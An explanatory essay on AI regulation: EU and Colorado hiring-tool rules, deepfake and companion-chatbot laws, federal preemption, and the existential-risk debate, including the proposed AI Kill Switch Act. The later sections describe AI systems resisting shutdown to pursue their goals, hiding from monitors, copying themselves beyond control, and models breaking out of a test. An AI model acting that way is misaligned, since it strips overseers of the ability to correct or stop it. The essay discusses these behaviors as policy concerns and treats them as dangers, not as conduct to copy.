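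| Machine-readable marks on AI content, for generators already on the market before August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
| Duties for high-risk uses in Annex III | 2 December 2027 |
| Duties for high-risk products in Annex I | 2 August 2028 |
| Duties for older high-risk systems meant for public authorities | 2 August 2030 |

The Annex III duties were originally due to start on 2 August 2026. The European Union said it delayed them because technical standards were late and some member states had not set up their authorities in time, which would have made compliance needlessly expensive. The amendments that delayed the duties also widened permission to process sensitive personal data, such as ethnicity, to find and correct bias. Deployers may now do this too, under strict safeguards, but the new permission does not require anyone to look for bias.

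### Colorado's replacement law

Colorado passed the first comprehensive state AI law in the US in May 2024 but repealed it before it took effect. It would have required companies to take reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination. According to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler, the start date moved from February to June 2026, and the law drew industry criticism and a federal legal challenge. On 14 May 2026 Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement, *Senate Bill 26-189*, which takes effect on 1 January 2027. DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026) notes that the new law drops the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination.

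The new law applies to the use of automated technology to "materially influence" a consequential decision about a person's education, employment, housing, finance, insurance, healthcare or essential government services. The program's output must affect the outcome and be more than a minimal factor in the decision. Ranking or scoring people counts as material influence. The law sets no minimum size for the company or the model.

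Deployers owe most of the duties. They must notify people that they use such technology, though a prominent public notice or link is enough. If the decision goes against someone, the deployer has 30 days to describe in plain language the decision and the program's part in it. The person can then have false personal data corrected and ask for a review by a trained human with the power to change the decision, "to the extent commercially reasonable". Developers must tell deployers what the program is for, what kinds of data it was trained on and where it shouldn't be used. Both must keep records for at least three years.

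Only the state attorney general can enforce these duties. If a violation can be fixed, the company first gets 60 days to do so, unless it acted knowingly or repeatedly. The Colorado General Assembly gave the attorney general's department $46,190 to implement the law in its first budget year, assuming it would need two-fifths of one extra employee. That is very little money for policing every employer, bank and landlord in the state that uses a scoring program.

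The definitions address some of the criticism of the Texas bill that Ball and Ramakrishnan discussed. They exempt advertising, so an employer who posts a job on social media doesn't owe explanations to people who never saw it. They also exempt calculators, spam filters and routine scheduling, as well as general chatbots, as long as nobody markets or intends the chatbots for consequential decisions and their terms of use forbid that use. An employer who deliberately asks a chatbot to rank applicants has probably lost the exemption, since the employer intends the forbidden use.

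Businesses and consumer groups are still arguing over the detailed rules. The attorney general's department published a second draft on 6 October 2026 and held a hearing on 26 October. The US Chamber of Commerce's *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026) asked for at least twelve months to comply and a narrower reading of "materially influence". The department had offered only a non-binding commitment to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" at first. EPIC, a privacy group, and two other organisations asked for stronger rules.

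The start date is also uncertain. The AI company xAI sued over the old law in April, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) warns that the case could delay the new law. Mills reported in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (2026) that enforcement was suspended.

### A hiring tool under both laws

A hypothetical ten-person company sells a program that scores CVs from 0 to 100. A retailer with shops in Dublin and Denver uses it to screen job applications and interviews the fifty highest scorers for each job. The company trained the program on records of whom past employers had hired. Those employers avoided people with career gaps, so the program gives such people low scores, including women who took time off to raise children.

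The program runs on a small language model with 100 million parameters, trained on 10 billion fragments of text. A common estimate of training compute is six operations per parameter per fragment:

6 × 10^8 × 10^10 = 6 × 10^18 operations

This is about 17 million times below the American threshold of 10^26. A gaming computer that performed 10^14 operations a second could finish the training in about 17 hours. A threshold low enough to cover the program would therefore also cover many students and hobbyists. It would still treat a model that screens applicants the same as a model of equal size that labels holiday photos.

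In Dublin, the AI Act applies to the program because it is used for recruitment. Shumaker's *EU AI Act* (2026) lists recruitment among the high-risk uses that carry legal duties from 2 December 2027. From then on, a company that launches such a program must check the training data for bias and correct any it finds. This check should expose the problem with career gaps. The retailer must tell applicants and its workers' representatives about the program and appoint someone to oversee it. A rejected applicant can ask the retailer to explain the program's role in the decision.

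However, if the company lawfully sells even one copy before that date, the duties don't apply to later copies unless the design changes significantly. This large loophole gives companies a reason to sell early and then leave the design alone. A company that rebuilt its program to remove the bias might become subject to the Act, while a competitor that kept its biased program would not.

If the new law starts on time, it will cover the program in Denver from 1 January 2027, because the program's scores determine who gets an interview. The small company must tell the retailer about the program's data and known limits. The retailer must post a notice and, within 30 days of rejecting an applicant, explain what part the score played. An applicant can correct a wrong employment date but not the score, because the right to correction excludes predictions and scores. A human may review the case.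 The law does not require anyone to test whether the program disadvantages women.

The EU's rules fit the argument better than Colorado's because they require someone to look for the pattern that no single applicant can see. Colorado's rules are weaker but are due to take effect eleven months sooner.

Even if the company had built its program on one of the largest models, nobody would have to check the interview scores. That model's developer might owe duties under a frontier-model law, but those duties concern catastrophes.

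### Deepfakes and companion chatbots

Legislators have gone furthest against sexual deepfakes. Since 2 December 2026, the EU has banned AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. A provider breaks the ban if it sells a system for that purpose, or if such material is a foreseeable and reproducible result of its system and it hasn't taken reasonable precautions, such as filtering requests. An ordinary user breaks it only by making the material on purpose. The EU explains that developers may still build models technically capable of producing it, so even this ban applies to what companies sell and how people use it.

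The law firm Steptoe (2026) tracks selected US federal AI bills, and by August only one on its list had become law, the TAKE IT DOWN Act of May 2025. The Act makes it a crime to publish intimate images of someone without their consent, including AI-generated ones, and requires platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a valid request.

Companion chatbots, which imitate a friend or partner, have separate rules. The EU requires providers to make sure people know they are talking to a machine, unless it is obvious. California's SB 243, in effect since January 2026, also requires operators to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts, and to remind known minors every three hours to take a break. Injured users can sue under SB 243, but not under Colorado's law on automated decisions. Colorado passed its own chatbot law, HB 26-1263, in 2026, and the attorney general's department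 is writing the rules for it and the automated-decision law together.

### Why there are few limits on replacing workers

Most voters would probably name job loss first among the forms of disruption, yet most proposals about it would only collect information or help people retrain. Mills reports that since 1 October 2026 Connecticut has required employers to state in their legal notices of mass layoffs whether AI was involved. In Congress, Senators Josh Hawley and Mark Warner proposed in November 2025 that large companies report AI-related layoffs to the Department of Labor. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 suggested federal money for rapid retraining. New York's LOADinG Act of 2024 is a rare binding limit. It bars state agencies from using automated systems to displace their own employees, but does not apply to private companies.

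Employers break no existing norm when they replace workers with machines, so a rule against replacing clerks with AI would need a new principle. Its supporters would have to explain why AI differs from the spreadsheet and the tractor. A rule against biased hiring software, by contrast, extends a principle against discrimination that most countries already accept.

Anderljung and Hazell compare misuse with use, which raises another difficulty for rules meant to prevent job loss. The same use that puts a clerk out of work also lowers the employer's costs and perhaps its customers' prices, so a limit on it can hardly prevent the harm without also preventing the benefit.

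The trigger would also be hard to write. An employer that wants fewer staff can stop hiring and wait for people to leave, or blame the layoffs on weak sales. Connecticut's rule has the same weakness, since it relies on employers to say why they dismissed people. Employers can also have an incentive to exaggerate the role of automation, because a company in trouble may prefer to tell investors that it is automating.

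Money can also make up for a lost wage in a way that it cannot for a pandemic. Unemployment insurance, wage subsidies and taxes on profits can help displaced workers while employers continue to automate. Reporting is therefore a sensible first step if displacement is gradual. If it is fast, the reports will mostly document what has already happened, and help will depend on programmes that Congress has already funded.

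### Whether existing law is enough

The main objection to all these rules is that the conduct they address is already unlawful. BusinessGhana's *The race to regulate AI sparks shutdown* attributes this view to Nathan Leamer, who runs Build American AI, the advocacy arm of a pro-industry political committee. Leamer thinks existing fraud and product liability laws can deal with harm from AI, and that companies should be free to move fast and settle problems in court later.

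There are good arguments for this view. Employment law forbids discrimination whether or not a manager uses software, and Colorado's new law provides that using an automated system is no defence to a discrimination claim. Special rules for software also have the odd result that a manager who uses a fairer program owes applicants notice and an explanation, while a prejudiced manager who reads every CV personally owes them neither. And courts can look at what happened, whereas a legislature has to guess which uses will cause harm.

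Supporters of new rules mostly accept that existing law forbids the right things, but they argue that people can't use it without evidence. A woman whose application never reached a human may not know that a program scored her, let alone that it scores women lower. Courts can settle such problems later only if someone is able to bring a case.

Supporters of rules on AI use also argue that AI can spread bias more widely than a person can. A biased manager affects the applicants to one company, who can apply elsewhere. If hundreds of employers buy the same biased hiring program, it may reject the same people at all of them, and the first successful lawsuit could come years later.

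It can also be unclear who is responsible. The employer can say that it trusted the developer's program, and the developer can say that it never rejected anyone. In Mobley v. Workday, filed in 2023, Derek Mobley sued Workday, which supplies hiring software, after employers using its system had rejected him more than a hundred times. In July 2024 a federal judge in California let the case proceed on the theory that Workday had acted as the employers' agent. So existing discrimination law can apply to a developer, but it took well over a year to establish that the claim could go forward.

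Colorado's law assigns responsibility more directly. In a discrimination case, the court divides fault between developer and deployer according to what each did. A developer is liable only for uses it intended, advertised or agreed to. A contract cannot make one pay for the other's discrimination, so a large software company cannot shift all the risk to a small business.

Colorado's law only partly solves the problem of proof. An applicant learns that a program scored her and what kinds of data it used, and a court may later order the retailer to hand over its records. She still doesn't learn how other women fared. Since July 2023, New York City has addressed this more directly by requiring employers who use certain automated hiring tools to publish a yearly independent audit that compares selection rates by sex and race.

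The objection therefore seems right about prohibitions, since a new ban on discriminatory software would add little in places that already ban discrimination. It seems wrong about evidence, because rules that make the figures available allow the existing ban to be enforced. The need for such rules has arguably grown in the US, because in April 2025 President Trump told federal agencies to give low priority to cases based only on unequal outcomes. The objection doesn't apply to job loss, since existing law doesn't generally forbid automation.

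### The state laws that the December 2025 order would spare

On 11 December 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14365, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which aims to replace differing state AI laws with one "minimally burdensome" national standard. The order can't repeal those laws, so it puts pressure on the states. It set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, directed the Commerce Department to identify "onerous" ones, and made states with such laws ineligible for some broadband funding. It also directed two White House advisers to draft a federal law that would preempt (override) state AI laws.

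That draft had to preserve otherwise lawful state rules on child safety, most aspects of data centres and computing infrastructure, and the state's own purchase and use of AI. The order allowed for further exceptions. These exceptions apply only to the draft law, so the order as written doesn't stop the task force from suing over a child-safety law.

Child safety is the only one of the three exceptions that addresses a harm. The other two protect a state's control over its land and its own offices. The list is therefore evidence of agreement on one part of the societal-disruption argument, and later events are consistent with this. The White House's legislative framework of March 2026 also covered child safety, according to the law firm Proskauer (2026). *White House offers to trade state AI preemption* (Stan, 2026) reports that in June the administration was negotiating to override state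 AI laws in return for a children's online safety act, federal age verification and the NO FAKES Act, which concerns AI copies of people's voices and likenesses. Free-speech groups objected, so the agreement that children need protection doesn't extend to how to protect them.

The agreement breaks down over discrimination. The order singles out Colorado's 2024 law and warns that its ban on algorithmic discrimination "may even force AI models to produce false results". Requiring a program to select two groups at equal rates can indeed make it less accurate if the groups differ on average in what it predicts. But the hiring program in the example above is accurate only about whom past managers chose, so if they were unfair, its accurate predictions are unfair too. Whether a law against unequal outcomes distorts the results or corrects an injustice depends on what the program was predicting,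 and the order doesn't draw that distinction. In July 2026, two months after Colorado repealed the law, a new federal proposal named it again (Sequeira, 2026, *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*).

The order's list omits job loss and the catastrophes behind the other two rationales. ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) reported that six months after the order, states were increasingly passing AI laws anyway.

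Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a different approach in a bipartisan House draft bill, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan published on 4 June. The bill would have barred state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models, according to eWeek's *AI Regulation Preemption Bill Could Reshape Enterprise Compliance* (2026). Colorado's rules on hiring would probably have survived because they regulate what employers do with a model, but a state rule on how companies train one would have been suspended for three years.

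## The existential-risk argument and rules against loss of control

The existential-risk argument is about a mistake that nobody could correct afterwards, because people would be dead or no longer in charge. By contrast, a court can order an employer to stop using a biased hiring program, even if the order comes years late. The argument has four premises.

The first is that AI systems may come to exceed human ability at almost everything, including the design of better AI. Writers call such a system a superintelligence. Max Tegmark, an MIT professor who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, gives the usual reason in *Superintelligence*, a late-2025 debate on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution. He argues that the brain is a biological computer and that no law of physics stops people from building a better one.

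The second premise is that the system's goals may differ from ours. The philosopher Nick Bostrom holds that intelligence and goals are independent, so a very capable system could have almost any goal. A common objection is that such an intelligent system would see that a goal like filling the world with paper clips is silly. Defenders reply that the system might understand exactly what its makers had wanted and still have no reason to want it too. Because a training algorithm sets a model's weights, the makers can't simply look up which goal it has learned.

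Third, the system may resist correction. A system can reach almost any goal more easily if it stays switched on and controls more resources. Bostrom's imaginary paper-clip-making machine therefore gets rid of people, because they might turn it off and their bodies contain atoms it could use. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) recounts a similar story, usually credited to the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, in which a machine told to solve the Riemann hypothesis takes over the Earth's resources to build more computers. The machine would have to plan and act in the world to do this, which takes more than great mathematical ability.

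The last premise is that the loss of control would be permanent, because a system able to outwit people could keep them from regaining it. Tegmark contrasts this with nuclear war, which would leave about 1% of Americans alive even in the worst calculations he has seen.

Someone who gives each of the four premises a 50% chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, multiplies these probabilities and gets about 6% for the conclusion. But several companies and governments are trying to build such systems, and one failure could be enough to cause a catastrophe, so the risk to the world is higher than the risk from any single system.

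### Why the law could not learn from the accident

Most safety law grew out of accidents. Tegmark says that people invented cars, some people died, and governments then introduced seat belts and speed limits. Liability works similarly, since an injured person sues and other companies learn to be careful to avoid paying damages themselves. Insurers set premiums from records of past losses. All of these methods require survivors, and usually a series of accidents small enough to study.

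Dean Ball, Tegmark's opponent in the debate, accepts much of this. Ball, who co-wrote the proposal to regulate developers by their research spending and helped draft the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, says liability deals poorly with rare but enormous losses.

Liability gives companies too little reason to prevent such losses. Suppose a company worth $1 trillion runs a one-in-10,000 risk of causing $100 trillion of damage. The expected harm to the public is $10 billion. The company can't lose more than it has, so its own expected loss is only $100 million. Liability therefore gives it reason to spend about a hundredth as much on prevention as the expected harm would justify.

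A 1% annual risk of extinction comes to about 63% over a century if it never falls. With an ordinary hazard, the risk would fall because the first accident would lead to better rules, but extinction would leave no one to make them.

If the argument is right, the law has to apply while a system is still under development, and it makes sense to require the developer to show that the system is safe even if there is no evidence yet that it is dangerous. But some remedies could also be irreversible. A single world authority with the only advanced AI might become impossible to remove, and Ball worries about roughly this kind of tyranny. The argument should therefore support precautions that a later government could undo, such as a pause.

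### Sudden takeover and accumulated harm

In the paper-clip story, the end comes suddenly. Kasirzadeh calls this "decisive" risk and contrasts it with "accumulative" risk, in which many smaller AI harms weaken society over years until a shock causes a collapse from which it can't recover. Climate change is comparable, since no single emission does much harm.

Kasirzadeh's example is set in 2035. Fake videos and personalised propaganda have made people distrust the news and one another. Criminals break into networks through smart fridges, governments use AI to watch their citizens, and trading programs make markets unstable. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts off electricity on three continents. Markets crash, riots spread, and governments busy with their own crises can't organise a joint response. Regional conflicts grow into wars. All of this happens without a superintelligence and without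 anyone setting out to end civilisation.

One objection to the accumulative version is that past civilisations collapsed without humanity dying out. Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is much more closely connected, as COVID-19 showed when a local outbreak disrupted economies worldwide. This explains how a collapse could spread, but not why the survivors could never rebuild. The accumulative version is therefore weakest on permanence, the premise that separates existential risk from other disasters.

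Kasirzadeh's scenario also makes the rationales harder to separate. Its early part fits the societal-disruption argument, and the attack on the power grid fits the mass-destruction argument. If Kasirzadeh is right, a rule against deepfakes or mass surveillance also reduces existential risk a little, and people who worry about bias today have less reason to quarrel with people who worry about extinction.

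Kasirzadeh recommends strict central control of superintelligence research and a network of local bodies, similar to environmental agencies, to watch for the slower harms. No single deepfake or trading program brings society measurably closer to collapse, so the accumulative argument doesn't give legislators a separate trigger for regulation. It mostly strengthens the case for rules that the societal-disruption rationale already supports. Kasirzadeh's advice against connecting every important system to one superintelligence is more specific. A rule could apply when an AI system is connected to a power grid, and it would help against both kinds of risk.

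### The House shutdown bill

The fear of sudden loss of control leads to a different set of provisions, which mostly give someone the power to say no.

| Provision | Trigger | Duty | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shutdown bill (US House, July 2026) | A serious incident involving a large company's AI system | Keep a working off switch and obey orders to use it | The Secretary of Homeland Security |
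| Proof of safety before development (2023 proposal) | Training above a "danger threshold" | Show that the risk of extinction is acceptably low | A regulator certified by an international body |
| International compute cap (2023 proposal) | Training above 10^24 operations | Do not train the model | The international body |
| Ban on superintelligence (2025 statement) | Development of AI that far outperforms all humans | Stop until scientists and the public agree | Not specified |

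Only the shutdown bill, the *AI Kill Switch Act*, has reached a legislature. Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced it in the U.S. House of Representatives on 23 July 2026. It would cover an AI system if developing it took more than $100 million of computing power at US cloud prices, and if the company offers it to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. The company would have to be able to stop the system running, cut off its users and shut it down.

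The company would have 15 days to report a "covered incident". These incidents include cases in which a system sabotages an instruction to shut down, hides its abilities or actions from monitoring, or pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend. They also include unintended conduct that kills at least ten people or does $100 million of damage.

After such an incident, the Secretary could order anything from suspending some accounts to a full shutdown, after consulting the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence. A company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours, but it would have to obey in the meantime, and five days without a reply would count as a refusal. It could also go to a federal appeals court. Fines could reach $2 million a day, or $20 million a day for defying an order. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill*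 (2026) reported in late November that the bill was still in committee and that Lieu, whom House Democrats had just elected caucus chair, wanted it passed before the end of this Congress.

The Secretary can act only once an incident "has occurred", which would be too late if the incident were a takeover. But several of the listed incidents, such as a system hiding its actions from a monitor, are warnings that may come before anyone is hurt.

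The bill's coverage is a bigger problem. *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) presents the bill as a response to the breach of Hugging Face by OpenAI's models and the shutdown of Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models under export law, but the bill doesn't clearly cover either event. Its definition of an incident excludes "red-teaming or other structured testing", and the breach began in a test. One of the models involved had not been released, according to *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (Roll Call, 2026), so it may not have counted as a covered system either.

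The bill defines red-teaming as something that happens in a controlled environment, so a lawyer could argue that the test no longer counted as red-teaming once the models got out, though a court might disagree. In Anthropic's case, researchers had found a way around the safeguards, and no model had pursued a goal of its own. The bill would have the department update the definitions of covered companies and systems every year, but does not give it the power to update the definition of an incident.

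An off switch also works only while the system runs on computers the company controls. A system as capable as the one described in the argument might first copy itself elsewhere, or behave well until it no longer needed to hide. The bill is therefore better suited to early, clumsy failures, which are still well worth stopping. Reports of these failures could also give regulators small accidents to learn from, which they would otherwise lack if the argument is right. ControlAI, which campaigns against superintelligence, supports the bill on similar terms, calling it a good step but asking for more work on extinction risk.

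### Limits on internal use and on training

A company can lose control of a model long before releasing it. Developers use their newest models to write software and run experiments, which can give those models access to the company's own systems. A rule that applies only from release does not cover this period.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to periodically send the state a summary of any assessment they make of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally. But the company still decides whether to go ahead with that use. A real limit would require the company to satisfy a regulator before its staff gave a new model access to important systems.

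*Taking control* (Miotti, 2025) proposes intervening even earlier. The plan, first written for the UK's 2023 summit, would require companies that use more than a certain amount of training compute to show that a model is safe before they develop it. For example, they might have to show that they understand how the model reaches its conclusions and that it can't deceive people on its own initiative. Miotti admits that experts don't yet know how to show this.

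Only a new international laboratory, the Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC), could train models above a higher threshold. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that matches people in all areas.) MAGIC would set the threshold and lower it as better algorithms produced more capable models with the same computing power. It would also maintain an international off switch, and regulators would practise using it. In one drill, they would have OpenAI withdraw ChatGPT for a few minutes. Lieu's bill would be better with a similar requirement, since it requires companies to have a shutdown procedure but doesn't require them to test it.

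Miotti suggests starting the cap at 10^24 operations. This is a hundredth of the usual American threshold, so the cap would forbid training any model that qualifies as a frontier model under American law. Other proposals set similar limits. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), which credits the MAGIC plan to Miotti and Wasil, also describes a proposal by Bilge with a threshold of 10^23. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) would prohibit new training above 10^24 and monitor training from 10^22.

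*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) points out that under a cap on computing power, progress would continue through better data and algorithms. The 2025 draft agreement therefore also restricts some research, and would check compliance through interviews and whistleblowers. Restricting research makes the proposal more complete but much harder to accept. Inspectors can find a large data centre more easily than an algorithm worked out on a whiteboard, and a state that polices such research has to police what scientists tell one another.

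*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) offered governments a draft based partly on the nuclear non-proliferation and chemical weapons treaties. Miotti envisaged most of the major AI powers signing within a year of the UK summit, but none did.

The simplest proposal is to ban the development of superintelligence. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a prohibition until there is "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and strong public support. Signatories included Steve Bannon and a former chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The statement doesn't specify who would judge whether scientists agree, or how anyone would detect a violation. Tegmark says the vagueness was deliberate, because the public has to agree on a ban before experts can settle its wording.

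### Whether states already have a duty to act

In *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) argue that international law already obliges states to regulate AI to reduce the risk of extinction, even though nobody knows how large that risk is. They treat the precautionary principle, which calls for acting before the science is settled, as a general principle of international law. They also rely on the right to life in human rights law, which obliges states to protect people from threats as well as not to kill them. As evidence of the risk, they cite a 2022 survey in which more than a third of AI researchers said that AI could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as all-out nuclear war.

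The argument is weakest where it moves from an uncertain risk to a binding duty. Druzin and colleagues acknowledge that lawyers still debate what the precautionary principle requires and that scientists disagree about whether AI threatens humanity's existence. In 1998 the World Trade Organization's Appellate Body declined to decide whether the principle was binding on all states, and in 2011 a chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea found only a trend toward making it so.

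The duty must also require some minimum of evidence. Druzin and colleagues stress that experts generally agree the risk is above zero, but the risk that a ban on advanced AI would prevent the discovery of a vaccine against the next pandemic is also above zero. If any risk above zero created a duty, states would have to both ban advanced AI and promote it. Whether the evidence on AI meets that minimum is the point in dispute.

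A recent human rights case partly supports the argument. In *Cannavacciuolo v. Italy* (January 2025), the European Court of Human Rights held that Italy had violated the right to life by failing to deal with toxic waste that criminals had dumped and burned near Naples. Italy was not excused because nobody had proved how the pollution affected a particular resident, so uncertainty doesn't always release a state from its duty to protect life. But the waste already existed, and the authorities had known for years that it was dangerous. A court would have to go much further to apply the duty to superintelligence, because experts disagree about whether the danger will ever exist.

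Even a court willing to do so would probably ask only for reasonable measures, and a government might satisfy it by requiring companies to test their models and report incidents. The legal argument is useful against a government that refuses to consider the problem, but it can't settle whether that government should adopt a compute cap.

### Whether the danger is too speculative to legislate on

Ball thinks the case for banning superintelligence assumes its conclusion, because people define superintelligence as something that would take over and then warn that building it would be dangerous. He can see, step by step, how AI might help someone make a virus, but he has found no equally persuasive account of how AI would cause extinction.

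Ball also doubts that a statute could define superintelligence. He expects that by about 2030 an AI system will have solved the outstanding problems in mathematics, write better code than any person and speed up AI research. He thinks this system could well be harmless, but a ban on superintelligence might forbid it. In practice, he says, legislators would end up allowing GPT-6 and prohibiting GPT-7.

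Tegmark responds that the law doesn't need to define superintelligence. It can list unacceptable outcomes, such as the overthrow of the government, and require companies to show independent experts that their products won't cause them. Requirements would range from almost none for translation software to strict ones for the most capable systems. His model is the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves medicines before companies can sell them.

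He illustrates this with thalidomide, a drug for morning sickness that he says caused more than 100,000 American babies to be born without arms or legs. In fact, the FDA withheld approval and most of the roughly 10,000 affected babies were born in other countries, which supports his case better than his own account does.

Licensing by outcome solves the problem of definition, but it requires companies to prove that something won't happen. Ball notes that aviation regulators check that a plane's parts, such as turbine blades, meet known standards, rather than asking for proof that it will never crash. Tegmark prefers the example of nuclear plants, whose builders must show that a meltdown would be expected less than once in 10,000 years. Engineers can estimate this because they know how pumps and valves fail. Nobody has a comparable method for AI, and Tegmark doubts that any company could yet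 meet such a standard for a superintelligence. His licence would therefore amount to a ban on the most capable systems until the science improves, and he would accept a wait of twenty years.

How reasonable that sounds depends heavily on the probability of disaster. Tegmark puts it above 90% if governments do nothing, partly because he and his students calculated that a leading method for controlling superintelligence would fail 92% of the time even in their most optimistic scenario. Ball put it at 0.01%, and later wrote that he had made the number up on the spot because he considers the question unserious.

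Even a 0.01% risk of extinction, Ball's figure, amounts to 800,000 expected deaths in a population of eight billion. If a year's delay removed the whole risk but postponed medical advances that would have prevented 1% of the roughly 60 million annual deaths, it would cause 600,000 deaths, about as many as it prevented. A twenty-year delay would cause 12 million deaths but, on Tegmark's figure, save more than seven billion lives. These sums leave out future generations, whom many people who fear extinction consider most important.

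They also assume that the delay works, but it might not if other countries continued development. Tegmark expects China to stop its own companies from building superintelligence because the Communist Party would not want a machine to overthrow it. That motive is plausible, but the Party could misjudge a system as easily as an American company could.

Ball has changed his mind before. He opposed California's SB 1047 in 2024, when he saw little sign that the next models would be dangerous. After OpenAI released o1, which reasoned through problems before answering and did much better at biology and hacking than earlier models, he supported SB 53. He says he would also back a test for loss of control if someone could specify what a model had to do to pass.

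This is a fair standard, and some provisions can now meet it. A company can test whether a model sabotages its own shutdown or hides from a monitor, and lawmakers can describe these behaviors in a statute. OpenAI's models have also broken out of a test since the debate. The objection that the danger is too speculative is therefore weak against duties to report incidents and keep a working off switch, though it still has considerable force against a permanent ban.

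### Whether the argument serves incumbents

Another objection is that talk of extinction helps the companies that already lead the market, because it supports licensing rules that smaller companies can less easily afford. A licence that cost $20 million a year in tests and lawyers would take 0.1% of revenue from a company that earns $20 billion, but 20% from a start-up that earns $100 million. The heads of the three leading AI companies also signed a 2023 statement that called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority, which makes some people suspicious of their motives.

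On The Cognitive Revolution, Ball argues that banning superintelligence would give some approved group a monopoly. Researchers can't find out whether superintelligence is safe without building at least large parts of it, so any ban would need an exception for that group. He also expects professions that fear competition from AI to press a licensing agency to reject useful models because those models threaten jobs. Ball thinks the FDA shows how hard such a system is to change. Its trials test one treatment on many patients, which works badly for personalised cancer treatments, but the businesses that run the trials have an interest in keeping them.

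Tegmark replies that AI companies already receive special treatment, since a restaurant needs an inspection before it opens and a developer of superintelligence would not need one before release. He adds that the industry's lobbyists in Washington mostly argue against binding rules, which would be odd if such rules benefited their employers. However, a company can oppose regulation in general and still shape a particular rule to suit itself. Warnings about AI can also be true even if the people who give them stand to profit.

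The charge fits some provisions much better than others. Lieu's bill applies only above $500 million in revenue, so its costs would fall on the incumbents and not on most of their challengers. The compute cap would stop the leading companies from training the larger models they want to build. But the 2025 draft agreement prohibits only new training above the cap, so a company that already had a larger model could apparently keep selling it, while no competitor could train an equal. Governments that adopted such a cap would protect these companies from competition unless they also regulated the prices of the existing models or taxed the profits.

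## The criticism that all three miss what is new about AI

The suspicion that talk of extinction serves incumbents is also part of a broader criticism of all three rationales by James Wang, the investor whose essay listed them. (Reletter's *Weighty Thoughts*, a directory entry for the newsletter, lists Wang as a general partner at Creative Ventures, a firm whose investments the essay mentions.) In Weighty Thoughts, Wang grants that each rationale has "a seed of truth" but thinks they all miss what separates AI from other technologies.

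According to Wang, fear of mass destruction led to rules that track large training runs, while fear of disruption led lawmakers to propose restrictions on use, many of them ill-conceived. Wang says fear of extinction mostly attracts people who want to shut out competitors or who understand little about modern AI.

Wang argues that deliberate misuse is not what AI changes most, because people had already automated it. Before chatbots existed, criminals were holding unprotected databases to ransom, Russian troll farms were active around the 2016 US election, and telephone scammers were persuading elderly people to buy gift cards. AI makes each of these somewhat cheaper or more personal. It would have changed misuse far more if it had arrived before computers.

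Accidents are different, because AI can now do work that older software could not, which brings new benefits and new mistakes. Keyword filters judged CVs so badly that recruiters mostly read the CVs themselves. Driving on unfamiliar roads, building in rooms that are never quite square and diagnosing illness all involve too much variation for fixed rules.

Wang worries less about self-driving cars, which everyone knows can kill, than about uses that nobody else sees. One lawyer cited court cases that a chatbot had invented. ChatGPT at the time misdiagnosed eight in ten paediatric case studies, and some parents had surely asked it about a sick child. Wang compares such users to children running with scissors, and thinks nobody can keep track of them all. Better models make fewer mistakes, but users who rarely see mistakes also have less reason to check for them.

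This is a useful correction, though it has two gaps. Wang's examples of deliberate misuse are cyberattacks, propaganda, scams and military drones. None of them is the homemade pathogen, which is the main example in the mass-destruction argument. Nobody had automated the advice of an experienced virologist, so by Wang's own test a chatbot that could give it would be something new. (Whether chatbots can is a separate, empirical question.)

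The other gap concerns hiring software, one of Wang's main examples of accidental misuse. The societal-disruption rationale already covers such software, but it deals poorly with a manager who pastes fifty CVs into a chatbot without telling anyone. Colorado's new law probably applies to that manager's employer, but the applicants would never find out that a chatbot was used. Wang has therefore identified a difficulty in detecting misuse more than a harm that lawmakers overlooked.

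### Whether extinction scenarios contradict themselves

Wang divides extinction scenarios into two kinds and rejects both. In one, a brilliant machine turns on humanity. Wang objects that this assumes the machine would have human anger, fear or an instinct for self-preservation, whereas current AI fits curves to data and has no motives. A digital copy of a human brain might have such motives, and conceivably so might a program bred by repeated selection, but companies don't build their leading models by either method.

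In the other scenario, a machine misreads a command and kills everyone, like the paper-clip maker. Wang thinks such a machine would have to be too stupid to understand an instruction yet clever enough to defeat every army. An out-of-control excavator can kill people nearby without being clever, but it can't threaten humanity.

In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence Systems*, the legal scholar Matthew Scherer (2016) describes a case that fits neither kind, taken from a standard AI textbook. Designers tell a system to minimise human suffering. People always find some way to suffer, so the most effective solution is to have no people. Such a system is indifferent to what its designers wanted, which requires neither anger nor stupidity. The example removes the contradiction, though it doesn't show that anyone will build such a system. The OpenAI models that broke out of a test in July 2026 didn't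 need human emotions to do so either.

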